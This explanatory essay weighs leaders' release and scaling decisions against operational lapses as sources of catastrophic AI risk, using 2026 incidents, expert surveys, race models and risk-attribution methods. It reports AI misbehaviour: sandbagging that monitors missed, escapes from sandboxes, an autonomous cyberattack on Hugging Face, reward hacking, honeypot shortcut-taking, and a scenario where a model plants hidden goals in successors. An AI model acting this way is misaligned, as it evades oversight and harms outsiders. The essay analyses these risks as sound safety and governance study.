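# Release and scaling decisions versus operational lapses as the main source of catastrophic AI risk

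## The two views and what each one claims

Many researchers think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about where most of the danger comes from. On the decision view, it comes from company leaders' choices about how capable a system to build, how fast to build it, and who may use it. On the operations view, it comes from failures to carry out those choices, such as leaks, weak security and careless testing. Two events in 2026 illustrate the difference, though neither caused catastrophic harm.

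### One release and one leak

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, after its own tests had marked it as dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for grading the harm a model could do. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal.

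OpenAI had about four weeks' warning. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company wrote that it could not rule this level out. It then delayed parts of the work, added monitoring that can stop the model in the middle of a task, and trained Astra to refuse more. In tests designed to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The other safeguards would have to catch the remaining one in twelve or so. OpenAI judged the combined safeguards sufficient and released the model. It also disclosed that Astra could deliberately underperform in adversarial tests without the monitors noticing. Whether or not the release was wise, it was a decision OpenAI's leaders made with the test results available to them, not an operational lapse.

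In April, by contrast, Anthropic decided against making Claude Mythos Preview generally available. In the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests, Anthropic attributed the decision to the jump in capability. Its announcement, quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog, made wider access conditional on safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs. About 40 companies got early access so that they could strengthen their own security. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relayed Bloomberg's report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat also got access on the day of the announcement. One member reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from another firm. The group reportedly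 kept using the model, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company had no indication of activity beyond the vendor's systems.

### What the companies build, and how it gets out

An AI model of this kind consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and training is the process that sets them. The developer first has the model predict enormous quantities of text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training software shifts the weights towards whatever behaviour earned a reward. Sometimes the rewarded behaviour is not what the developer wanted. For example, a model that should repair a program may instead edit the checks that the program has to pass. Researchers call this reward hacking. A frontier model is one that is among the most capable at the time, or close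 to it. A scaling decision is a choice by leaders about how capable a system to train, and how fast.

Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can run the model and alter it, including by training away its refusals. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their frontier models and let customers send requests to machines that they or a partner control. The Discord group had this kind of access. Anthropic can cut off such users once it finds them, but it could not cut off someone who had stolen the weights.

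A release decision is a choice about who may use a model, when, and with which safeguards. Release can happen in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes Astra going first to a limited set of organisations and then, over the following days, to all paying ChatGPT subscribers and to outside developers. Release decisions also cover use inside the company, where staff may give a model access to code and computers months before any customer sees it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

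Companies test models in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the model away from other systems, but sandboxes can fail. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts one such failure. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. Days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack during internal testing.

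Misuse is a person's deliberate use of AI to cause harm. Misalignment is a model pursuing goals, or using methods, that its developers did not intend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates the two by whether the human user or the AI system bears primary responsibility for the harm. Either kind of harm can result from a decision or a lapse. A terrorist can use a model that a company released or one stolen from it, and a misaligned model can do damage after an approved launch or after escaping a badly configured sandbox.

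Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff leaves little time to notice and correct mistakes. Catastrophe means harm on the scale of mass death or a permanent loss of human control over the future, though definitions set different thresholds. Grey and Segerie put the threshold at about a tenth of the world's population and reserve "existential" for losses from which humanity never recovers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) counts several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order as catastrophic.

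### Where the split comes from

The division between choices and accidents goes back at least to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023). The paper lists four sources of catastrophe and describes the cause of each: malicious use (intentional), AI race (structural), organizational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal).

The decision view developed from the idea of an "AI race," in which competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems and everyone involved does what they intended to do. In the paper's military example, leaders believe they have a 10% chance of losing control of their weapons if they automate them and a 99% chance of losing a war if they don't, so they may rationally choose to automate.

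Under "organizational risks," the same authors list disasters in which they saw little competitive pressure. At Chernobyl, a state-run plant, an inadequately prepared night shift mishandled a safety test. In 1979, a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores because of a procedural failure and poor maintenance, and at least 66 people died. Their AI examples include systems being accidentally leaked or stolen.

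The fit with the two views is loose, because Hendrycks and colleagues also count failing to invest in safety research and suppressing staff concerns as organizational risks, and leaders choose both. Among later writers, Grey and Segerie treat races, accidents and corporate indifference all as amplifiers that make every other risk worse. Chin surveyed about a dozen classifications and found the categories "fairly subjective".

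### The decision view at its strongest

Every operational lapse involves a capability that some leader chose to create, so the scaling decision comes first in any chain of events that ends in disaster. A deliberate release also reaches far more people than most leaks do. A handful of people in a chat group got hold of Mythos, whereas OpenAI offered Astra to every paying ChatGPT subscriber. A company can also run its tests on schedule, guard its weights perfectly and still decide to launch a model it cannot control.

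Supporters add that competition rewards bad plans. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, part of the If Anyone Builds It online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, cites Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing, whose managers knew about and downplayed flaws in the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies are still giants of their industries. The same worry is now common inside the AI companies. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that many employees no longer believe the newest internal models can be released safely. Employees also told her they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety. Some insiders want to stop training new models altogether, which goes further than that summer's open letter calling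 for control over the pace of development.

The fact that release and scaling decisions come before operational lapses doesn't by itself make them the main source of risk. Every car crash also requires somebody to have built a car, but few people would call the decision to manufacture cars the main cause of crashes. Supporters of the argument also have to show that leaders could have foreseen the danger and had a real alternative.

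### The operations view at its strongest

Supporters of the operations view can accept that capability comes first and still point out that leaders now plan for more caution than their organisations can deliver. Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and held back certain larger runs for longer. But withholding a model is only as effective as the access controls that enforce it, and the controls on Mythos reportedly failed on the first day.

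Organisations can also fail when nobody is malicious and no race is pressuring them. Hendrycks and colleagues note that nuclear reactors have melted down even though their engineers work from well-established theory and test components to extremes. AI developers have no comparable theory. In the paper's example of an AI accident, OpenAI researchers mistakenly flipped the sign of the reward during a code cleanup, so a model meant to produce helpful, uplifting text was trained to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. Nobody stopped the training until the next morning. That model was harmless, but a single leak of a dangerous one could be permanent, because anyone who has the files can copy them.

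The usual remedy is defence in depth, which uses several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. It is vulnerable to common-cause failures, in which one event defeats several safeguards at once. For example, someone who steals an administrator's password might use it both to open the weights store and to switch off the alarm. People who hold the operations view expect mundane failures of this sort. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (Kendiukhov, 2026) argues that researchers have neglected them.

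Both views are claims about shares. Hardly anyone thinks that the other cause contributes nothing.

### Telling a decision from a lapse

An operational lapse is a failure to carry out what the organisation meant to do. One way to classify a borderline case, then, is to ask whether the organisation did what its leaders had decided.

A security team might ask for enough people to hold off a foreign intelligence service and get funding for only a third of them. If the foreign service then steals the weights, the theft traces back to the leadership's decision, because the team delivered the protection that the leaders had paid for, though newspapers would call it a security failure. If the leaders had approved the full request and an engineer had then left a server open, the theft would be due to a lapse.

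A shortened test period works the same way. If executives bring a launch forward and cut testing from six weeks to two, the testers may complete everything on the new schedule and still miss a behaviour that would have appeared in week four. The testers did their job, but the executives chose to launch the model knowing less about it. Cases like these look like lapses because the damage appears among the people who run the servers and the tests, not among the executives whose decision caused it.

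An ignored alert is usually an operational lapse, because no leader wanted it to be ignored. For example, a monitor raises an alert that requires the engineer on call to halt the run, but the engineer assumes it is a false alarm and does nothing. This starts to look like the result of a management decision if the monitor had raised two hundred false alarms that week and management had turned down a request to fix it.

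Whether leaders chose the risk created by an inadequate budget depends largely on what they knew. It is a stretch to say they chose it if they approved the budget without hearing that it was too small. But leaving the budget unchanged after a warning is a decision, and so is arranging things so that warnings never reach them.

By this test, the Mythos leak was a lapse, because Anthropic had decided to limit access to a closed list of users and failed to do so. But David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access. Anthropic's leaders had chosen to grant access that widely. The test classifies individual failures well enough, but a single event can involve both a lapse and a release decision.

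### If the problem is simply too hard

Aligning a system much smarter than people may also be so difficult that careful staff with well-meaning leaders, sound security and ample time would still fail. *The Problem*, a statement from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current understanding or methods. The companion site to *If Anyone Builds It* takes the same position about any team using anything like modern techniques, and adds that a company would almost certainly mishandle the job even if it were possible. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than their developers will be able to trick them, and that many existing safeguards will then stop working.

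OpenAI's results on Astra are mixed evidence here. In "honeypot" tests, which leave a forbidden shortcut open to see whether the model takes it, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the shortcut in 56% of trials without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. Such a large improvement from one model to the next is hard to reconcile with the idea that alignment work achieves nothing. But OpenAI also found Astra better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, which makes its clean score less reassuring. MIRI's claim is also about systems much more capable than either model.

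This "hard technical problem" usually counts towards the decision view. If no way of building the system is safe, careful execution cannot help, and the only choice left is whether to build it. A leader who has heard the argument and trains the system anyway has made a scaling decision. This reasoning is weaker if nobody could have foreseen the danger. It is also weaker when applied to a single company whose rivals would build the same system a few months later, because the choice that matters then belongs to governments or to the industry acting together.

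### Why the answer matters

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed almost entirely different remedies for their two categories of risk. To counter the AI race, they proposed safety regulation, international coordination and, eventually, public control of general-purpose AI. To reduce organizational risks, they proposed audits, multiple layers of defence and better information security.

The two views also imply different choices for an employee who wants to reduce the risk. On the operations view, the most useful job may be hardening the sandbox. On the decision view, that work could even do harm if it gives executives the confidence to train a model they shouldn't, and the employee would do better to argue against the training run or refuse to work on it. A board likewise has to decide whether to focus on the security budget or on its own power to stop a launch.

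Regulators are already choosing between the two views. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over allegedly unsafe testing, including the Hugging Face intrusion and more than 80 alleged escapes by AI agents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The suit targets how the company ran its tests, whereas a regulator who held the decision view would want to step in before the company trained the models.

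## How to divide a risk between causes that act together

One way to compare decisions with lapses is to ask what share of the risk of catastrophe would disappear if one of them were eliminated and everything else stayed the same. Epidemiologists who study causes of disease call this share an attributable fraction. The fractions for decisions and lapses often don't add up to 100%, because the total depends on how the causes combine, so a fraction above 50% isn't enough to show that either one is the main cause.

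The three structures below use probabilities chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow, not estimates of the real risk. R is the probability of catastrophe over some fixed period. "Removing decisions" means that leaders still make choices but stop making dangerous ones, such as launching a model they can't control.

### Separate routes

Suppose catastrophe can happen in two unrelated ways. Leaders might release a system that causes it even though everyone carries out the plan correctly, with probability a = 4%. Or a lapse might cause it without any dangerous decision, with probability b = 1%. For example, a coding error like OpenAI's flipped reward sign might make a dangerous model out of one that leaders had good reason to think safe. The world escapes only if neither happens, so

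R = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − 0.96 × 0.99 = 4.96%, or about 5%.

Removing decisions as a cause leaves a risk of 1%, a cut of about 80%, while removing lapses leaves 4%, a cut of about 19%. In this structure, it is reasonable to call decisions the main source of the risk.

The two cuts add up to slightly less than 100% because there is a small chance (0.04%) that both routes lead to catastrophe, in which case removing only one doesn't help. The gap grows as the risks grow. If each route had a 90% probability of catastrophe, the total risk would be 99%, and removing either route would only reduce it to 90%. Each cause would then have a share of about 9%, although removing both would eliminate the risk. So if disaster is nearly certain by each of several independent routes, closing just one reduces the total risk very little.

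### A joint route

Other catastrophes need several things to go wrong together. Leaders might train a dangerous system that they mean to keep locked up, a lapse might let it out, and the response might fail to contain it. Then

R = D × L × S,

where D is the probability that leaders build the dangerous system, L is the probability of a lapse if they do, and S is the probability that the response fails after that. S may itself combine the failure rates of several safeguards. With D = 0.5, L = 0.2 and S = 0.1, R is 1%.

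The risk R is zero if leaders never build the system, and also zero if nobody ever lets it escape. Decisions and lapses therefore each account for 100% of the risk, and their shares add up to 200%. A supporter of either view could truthfully say that fixing the cause they emphasise would remove all of the risk.

*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes a case like this among chickens. Some strains develop yellow shanks if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees only one develop yellow shanks and concludes that the condition is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible strain, sees yellow shanks only in the chickens fed yellow corn and blames the diet. Both farmers observed correctly, but there is no sensible way to divide the causation between genes and diet.

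The same thing could happen with AI companies. Someone comparing companies with equally dangerous models would find that the ones with poor security had the accidents, and would blame lapses. Someone comparing companies with equally poor security would find that the accidents happened where the models were most dangerous, and would blame decisions.

A cause's share also depends on how broadly people define it. Rothman and Greenland mention a 1960 claim that environmental factors cause as much as 90% of cancer. They point out that if "environment" means everything that isn't genetic, the correct figure is 100%, because some environmental factor plays a part in every case. Likewise, if "decision" includes the choice to build AI at all, decisions account for 100% of AI risk by definition.

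### A mixed case

The real risk probably includes all these kinds of routes. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 2% from decisions alone, 0.5% from lapses alone, and 1% from the two together. If at most one of these can happen, the total risk is 3.5%.

Removing decisions eliminates the decision-only and joint routes, which account for 3 of the 3.5 percentage points of risk, or about 86%. Removing lapses eliminates the lapse-only and joint routes, which account for 1.5 points, or about 43%. The two shares add up to about 129% because the joint route, which is about 29% of the risk, is counted in both.

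Smoking and asbestos show the same pattern in epidemiology. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) describes a hypothetical group of 1,000 people exposed to both, of whom 35 develop lung cancer. One would have developed it anyway, 9 cases are due to smoking alone, 4 are due to asbestos alone, and 21 require both. Removing smoking prevents 30 of the 35 cases, or 86%. Removing asbestos prevents 25, or 71% (the manuscript prints 61%, an arithmetic error).

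Ignoring the overlap leads to bad arguments. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that workplace exposures might cause as much as 40% of cancer. Some critics replied that smoking, diet and alcohol already accounted for so much cancer that far less than 40% was left. According to Rothman and Greenland, this reply was a fallacy, because several causes can contribute to the same case. It would be the same mistake to argue that lapses can account for at most 14% of AI risk because decisions account for 86%.

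### Making the shares add up

The shares add up to 100% only if we adopt a rule for dividing the joint route. One rule averages the reduction in risk from each repair over both possible orders. In the mixed case, if leaders first stop making dangerous decisions, the risk falls by 3 points, and eliminating lapses afterwards removes the last 0.5. In the opposite order, eliminating lapses removes 1.5 points and better decisions remove the other 2. On average, decisions get 2.5 points (71%) and lapses get 1 point (29%).

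This average is called the Shapley value, and game theory uses it to divide a joint result among players. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip (1981), in *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other and to Game Theoretic Values*, proved that an engineering measure of a component's importance equals the Shapley value under certain conditions. But the Shapley value splits the joint route evenly by convention, and no observation could show that the split was wrong. It also doesn't predict what a repair would achieve. A board that took 29% as the benefit of eliminating lapses would underestimate it, since the real figure is 43%.

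A more transparent rule gives the joint route its own share. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* describes "causal pie weights", which measure the contribution of each combination of causes and add up to 100%. In the mixed case, the weights would be 57% for decisions alone, 14% for lapses alone and 29% for both together. This rule suits the AI debate better than the Shapley value because readers can see how much of the risk each remedy would remove.

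A third rule, used in measures that Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip discuss, counts a component only when its failure comes last and triggers the disaster. A component that always fails earlier gets a weight of zero, even if the disaster could not have happened without it. By this rule, scaling decisions would have no share in the joint route, because leaders choose to build the system before anyone can leak it. People often reason this way without noticing. Rothman and Greenland observe that people think of the switch as the cause of a light going on and forget about the wiring, because flipping the switch is usually the last step.

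### Importance measures

Reliability engineers faced this problem long before AI companies did. Because nuclear plants have many backups, few components can cause a disaster on their own, and engineers needed ways to rank components whose failures matter only in combination. They developed several importance measures, which quantify different things.

Birnbaum importance, proposed by Zygmunt Birnbaum in 1969, is the probability of disaster if a component definitely fails minus the probability if it definitely doesn't. Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, show that this equals the rate at which the total risk changes with the component's failure probability when the others stay constant. In the joint route, the Birnbaum importance of a lapse is D × S = 0.05, and that of a dangerous decision is L × S = 0.02. Cutting the probability of a lapse from 20% to 19% would reduce the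 total risk two and a half times as much as cutting the probability of a dangerous decision from 50% to 49%.

This is because a one-point cut is a larger fraction of 20% than of 50%, not because lapses are the bigger cause. Haugen and Rausand say a possible weakness of the measure is that it ignores how likely the component is to fail. Multiplying the measure by that probability gives the improvement potential, which is how much the total risk would fall if the failure could never happen. For each cause in the joint route, this is the full 1%.

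Risk reduction worth expresses the same comparison as the ratio of the present risk to the risk that would remain without the cause. The table gives this ratio for the three illustrative structures.

| Structure | Total risk | Risk without decisions | Risk without lapses | Risk reduction worth of decisions | Risk reduction worth of lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate routes | 4.96% | 1% | 4% | 5.0 | 1.2 |
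| Joint route | 1% | 0 | 0 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Mixed case | 3.5% | 0.5% | 2% | 7.0 | 1.75 |

Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, recommended risk reduction worth for deciding what to improve. They defined risk achievement worth for deciding what to maintain. It is the factor by which risk would rise if a component were certain to fail. In the joint route, this factor is 5 for lapses, because the company currently has a lapse one time in five, and 2 for dangerous decisions. A security team can therefore be very valuable even when further spending on it would achieve little.

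All of these calculations change one probability and hold the others constant, which may be unrealistic. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip warned that failures in complex systems often happen in sequence or have a common cause. Leaders who build dangerous systems may also underfund security, a kind of dependence that the engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell has modelled. Suppose better leadership halved D and, by funding security better, also halved L. The risk in the joint route would then fall by 75%, compared with 50% from halving D alone. Ignoring this connection understates the importance of decisions.

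### Why the larger cause may not be the better target

Importance measures leave out how hard a cause is to fix. In nuclear regulation, engineers sort components by importance, then decide in a separate step how to treat each group, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*. Someone choosing how to reduce AI risk also needs to know how much risk a given amount of money or effort would remove.

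In the mixed case, decisions account for 3 percentage points of risk and lapses for 1.5. Work on lapses therefore reduces risk more if the same budget would prevent more than twice as large a share of lapses as of dangerous decisions. Suppose a budget could prevent either 30% of lapses through better security or 5% of dangerous decisions through campaigning and legal advice. The security work would remove 0.45 points of risk, and the campaigning and legal advice would remove 0.15. These numbers are also invented, and different ones could reverse the result. For example, a law that reliably prevented half of all dangerous decisions would remove 1.5 points, as much as eliminating every lapse.

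*Expert Survey: AI Reliability & Security Research Priorities* (2025) ranked safety work by multiplying experts' ratings of importance and tractability to get a "promise" score out of 25. Monitoring of AI agents, for example, scored 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability, which gave it a promise score of 19.7. Six of the ten most promising approaches concerned better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. This result doesn't favour either view, since leaders need evaluations to make good release decisions and staff can carry them out carelessly.

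### What counts of risks and incidents measure

Nobody has the data to replace the illustrative probabilities with real ones. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks described in other publications, may look like a source for them. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, which they updated in 2026, collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents and classified 1,480 of them by cause. They used three features:

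- **Entity:** AI systems cause 42% of the risks and humans cause 38%. The other 21% arise from interaction between the two or have no clear cause.
- **Intent:** 35% are expected outcomes of someone or something pursuing a goal, and 35% are unexpected. The source documents leave the rest unclear.
- **Timing:** 62% occur after deployment and 13% before it. The other 25% span both periods or have no specified time.

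Decisions and lapses can't be told apart by whether a human caused the harm, whether the harm was intended, or whether its cause came before deployment. A chief executive who approves a dangerous launch and an engineer who leaves a server open are both human causes. A decision can cause unintentional harm, as when leaders launch a model they wrongly believe to be safe, and a lapse can make intentional harm possible, as when a terrorist uses stolen weights. The decision to train a dangerous model and the lapse that leaks it can both happen before deployment.

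The percentages also reflect how often risks are described, not how likely they are. If thirty papers discussed deepfakes and one discussed the theft of a model, the theft could still be far more likely to kill millions of people. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture likelihood, severity or interactions between risks, and the joint route depends entirely on such an interaction.

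Records of real incidents have different problems. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview*, people caused about half of reported incidents intentionally, and only 2% occurred before deployment. But reporting is voluntary, and an AI classifier sorts the reports. Outsiders seldom hear about failures inside a laboratory, so the 2% may mostly reflect what the public can see. The most common purpose of the AI systems involved was making deepfake videos. We may learn little about the causes of a catastrophe from the causes of frequent, limited harms like these.

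### What experts have estimated

Surveys that ask about probabilities divide the risk by scenario rather than between release decisions and operational lapses. In an August 2020 survey, 75 researchers in AI safety and governance assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated the probability of five scenarios: three kinds of takeover or loss of control involving misaligned AI, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. The median estimate for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Respondents disagreed strongly despite the similar medians, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Any of the five could begin with a reckless launch or a leak, so even perfect agreement would not have shown which cause dominates.

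Five years later, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) noted that data were still lacking on which scenarios experts find most plausible.

The most detailed recent survey is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study in which 272 experts gave anonymous estimates, read each other's reasons and could then revise their answers. In late 2025, the experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks from the MIT repository would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no additional measures. The average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for concentration of power, 16.6% for competitive dynamics and 12.8% for false information.

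These five figures add up to 90%, but the total is meaningless because the categories overlap. If a race led a company to release an unsafe model that helped someone build a biological weapon, the event would fit under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability that at least one catastrophe would happen. They also set a low threshold for catastrophe, which a financial loss of more than $100 billion would meet. They report that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

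The figure for competitive dynamics may include risk from both release decisions and operational lapses, because it concerns developers who race to release unsafe systems, and racing can also lead to lapses by overworked staff. The closest category to the operations view is security vulnerabilities, which covers flaws in AI systems, software tools and hardware, but not ignored alerts or careless testing.

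The experts also estimated the risks if companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce them. The estimate for competitive dynamics fell by about 10 percentage points, to 7%, and the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell by about the same amount, to 12%. This could mean that both problems are fairly tractable. Saeri and colleagues say the estimates might also have fallen because work on these problems is already under way or because larger risks have more room to fall.

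When asked who should deal with the risks, the experts gave the highest ratings to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. One expert held developers responsible because they "decide the model design", which fits the decision view. But the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines these developers as organisations, so a high rating covers both the executives who approve a launch and the engineers who run the tests. To compare the two views, researchers would have to ask each expert for the three probabilities in the mixed case: catastrophe from a dangerous decision alone, from a lapse alone, and from the two together.

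## How scaling and release decisions could lead to catastrophe

A company can cause a catastrophe even if its staff carry out every instruction correctly. Because caution can put the company behind its competitors, its leaders train or deploy a system before they have safeguards that can control it, and the system then does irreversible harm.

### From competition to irreversible harm

A company that holds back a model for six months may lose customers, investors and researchers to a rival that doesn't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but any company or country that slows down alone risks defeat. Investors could lose a lot from a slowdown, since roughly 40% of the stock market depends on the story of AI growth, according to the same article. American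 companies and officials also fear that slowing down would give China the lead.

Leaders under this pressure usually have to decide using test results that leave room for doubt about whether a model is safe. For example, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. If the group with the model does somewhat better, someone has to decide how much better is too much and whether to delay for another month of testing, which will seem harder to justify if a rival is about to launch.

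A company may learn that scaling or releasing a model was a mistake only when it's too late to undo the decision. Companies can reverse most product failures by withdrawing or correcting the model, but blocking a terrorist's account doesn't take back a pathogen design the model has already supplied, and nobody can recall an open-weight model. A misaligned model might also copy itself to outside computers before its developer noticed anything wrong.

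### Danger without a public release

Leaders can also create this danger by using a model inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* explains that AI systems increasingly do the work of building their own successors. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code.

Suppose such a model is misaligned and its developers don't know. It writes part of the software that trains and tests the next model, and makes small changes that help the next model keep the same hidden goals. The engineers approve the changes because the software works. The next model does more of the work, and the engineers understand less of it. By the time anyone discovers the problem, the company may depend on systems it can't control, even though no customer has used them. When AI systems design better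 AI systems, researchers call it recursive self-improvement.

The Hugging Face attack showed on a small scale that an unreleased model can harm outsiders. OpenAI told Fortune that the more capable of the two models involved was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A rule that applies only at public launch wouldn't have covered this model.

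Outsiders also know little about how AI companies use their models internally. Anthropic has proposed publishing how much AI research AI systems do, how well staff oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It has released its own figures and intends to let independent evaluators check them.

### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety rational teams would give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

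After that, only the winner's safety level, s, matters. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, and suppose that neither knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Both start at the same safety level s, so each wins half the time. One team then considers cutting its safety by a small amount ε:

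- **Gain:** The team's chance of winning rises by about ε. Winning is worth s to it, because its AI succeeds with probability s and a rival's success is worth nothing. The gain is therefore about sε.
- **Cost:** The team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now less likely to succeed by ε. The cost is therefore about ε/2.

A team benefits from cutting safety as long as its safety level s is above 1/2, where the two effects balance. Both teams therefore choose s = 1/2, and the probability of disaster is 50%. In general, teams choose s = μ/(en), or total safety if μ is at least en.

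The table applies the formulas to other cases, all with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk, because losing to a rival matters less. Adding teams usually increases the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak.

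More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble on low safety, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions to stay ahead. Knowing each other's capabilities can be safer for teams than knowing only their own if enmity is low, as the second and fourth rows show, but it is at least as dangerous if enmity is high.

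These percentages aren't forecasts. The model has one race, one winner and one simultaneous choice, and nobody knows how to measure μ or e for real companies. It also assumes that every team delivers exactly the safety level it chose, so there are no operational lapses. The model therefore shows that dangerous decisions could be enough to cause a disaster, but it can't show that they matter more than lapses.

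### How safer technology can lead to a faster race

Better safety technology may not help, because rivals may respond to it by taking more risk. Economists call this risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies it in a race between two states for a military or political advantage.

In their model, each state learns more about the technology over time. In every period it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version makes a state more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Losing the race lowers a state's payoff by e, and a disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Since e is less than 1, both would rather lose than have a disaster.

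In one example, enmity is fairly low (0.3) and one state is a step ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20%, the leader and the laggard both wait, and they deploy only a weaker version if the laggard catches up. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits. Below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. A safety improvement that lowers the risk per deployment from just above 17% to just below it therefore increases the total risk of disaster, because the laggard then races recklessly instead of waiting.

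Further improvements reduce the total risk, since both sides are already deploying everything they can. They also help sooner when the rivals are bitter enemies, who would cut corners anyway. The problem is worst when rivals are cautious mainly because they fear the technology.

AI companies could react in a similar way to better containment. In the earlier joint route, leaders build a dangerous system with probability 0.5 and the total risk is 1%. Better sandboxes that halved the lapse rate would cut the risk to 0.5% if leaders changed nothing else. But if leaders felt safer and built the dangerous system with probability 0.8, the risk would be 0.8%, and more than half of the expected reduction would be lost. The security team would see the lapse rate fall by half, while the total risk fell by only a fifth.

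Outsiders can't easily tell whether this happens in practice. OpenAI released Astra after judging that its new safeguards were sufficient, which is how safeguards are meant to be used. The release would be risk compensation only if OpenAI would have withheld the model without them, and it would be a bad decision only if the remaining risk was greater than the risk of waiting.

### Company rules for stopping

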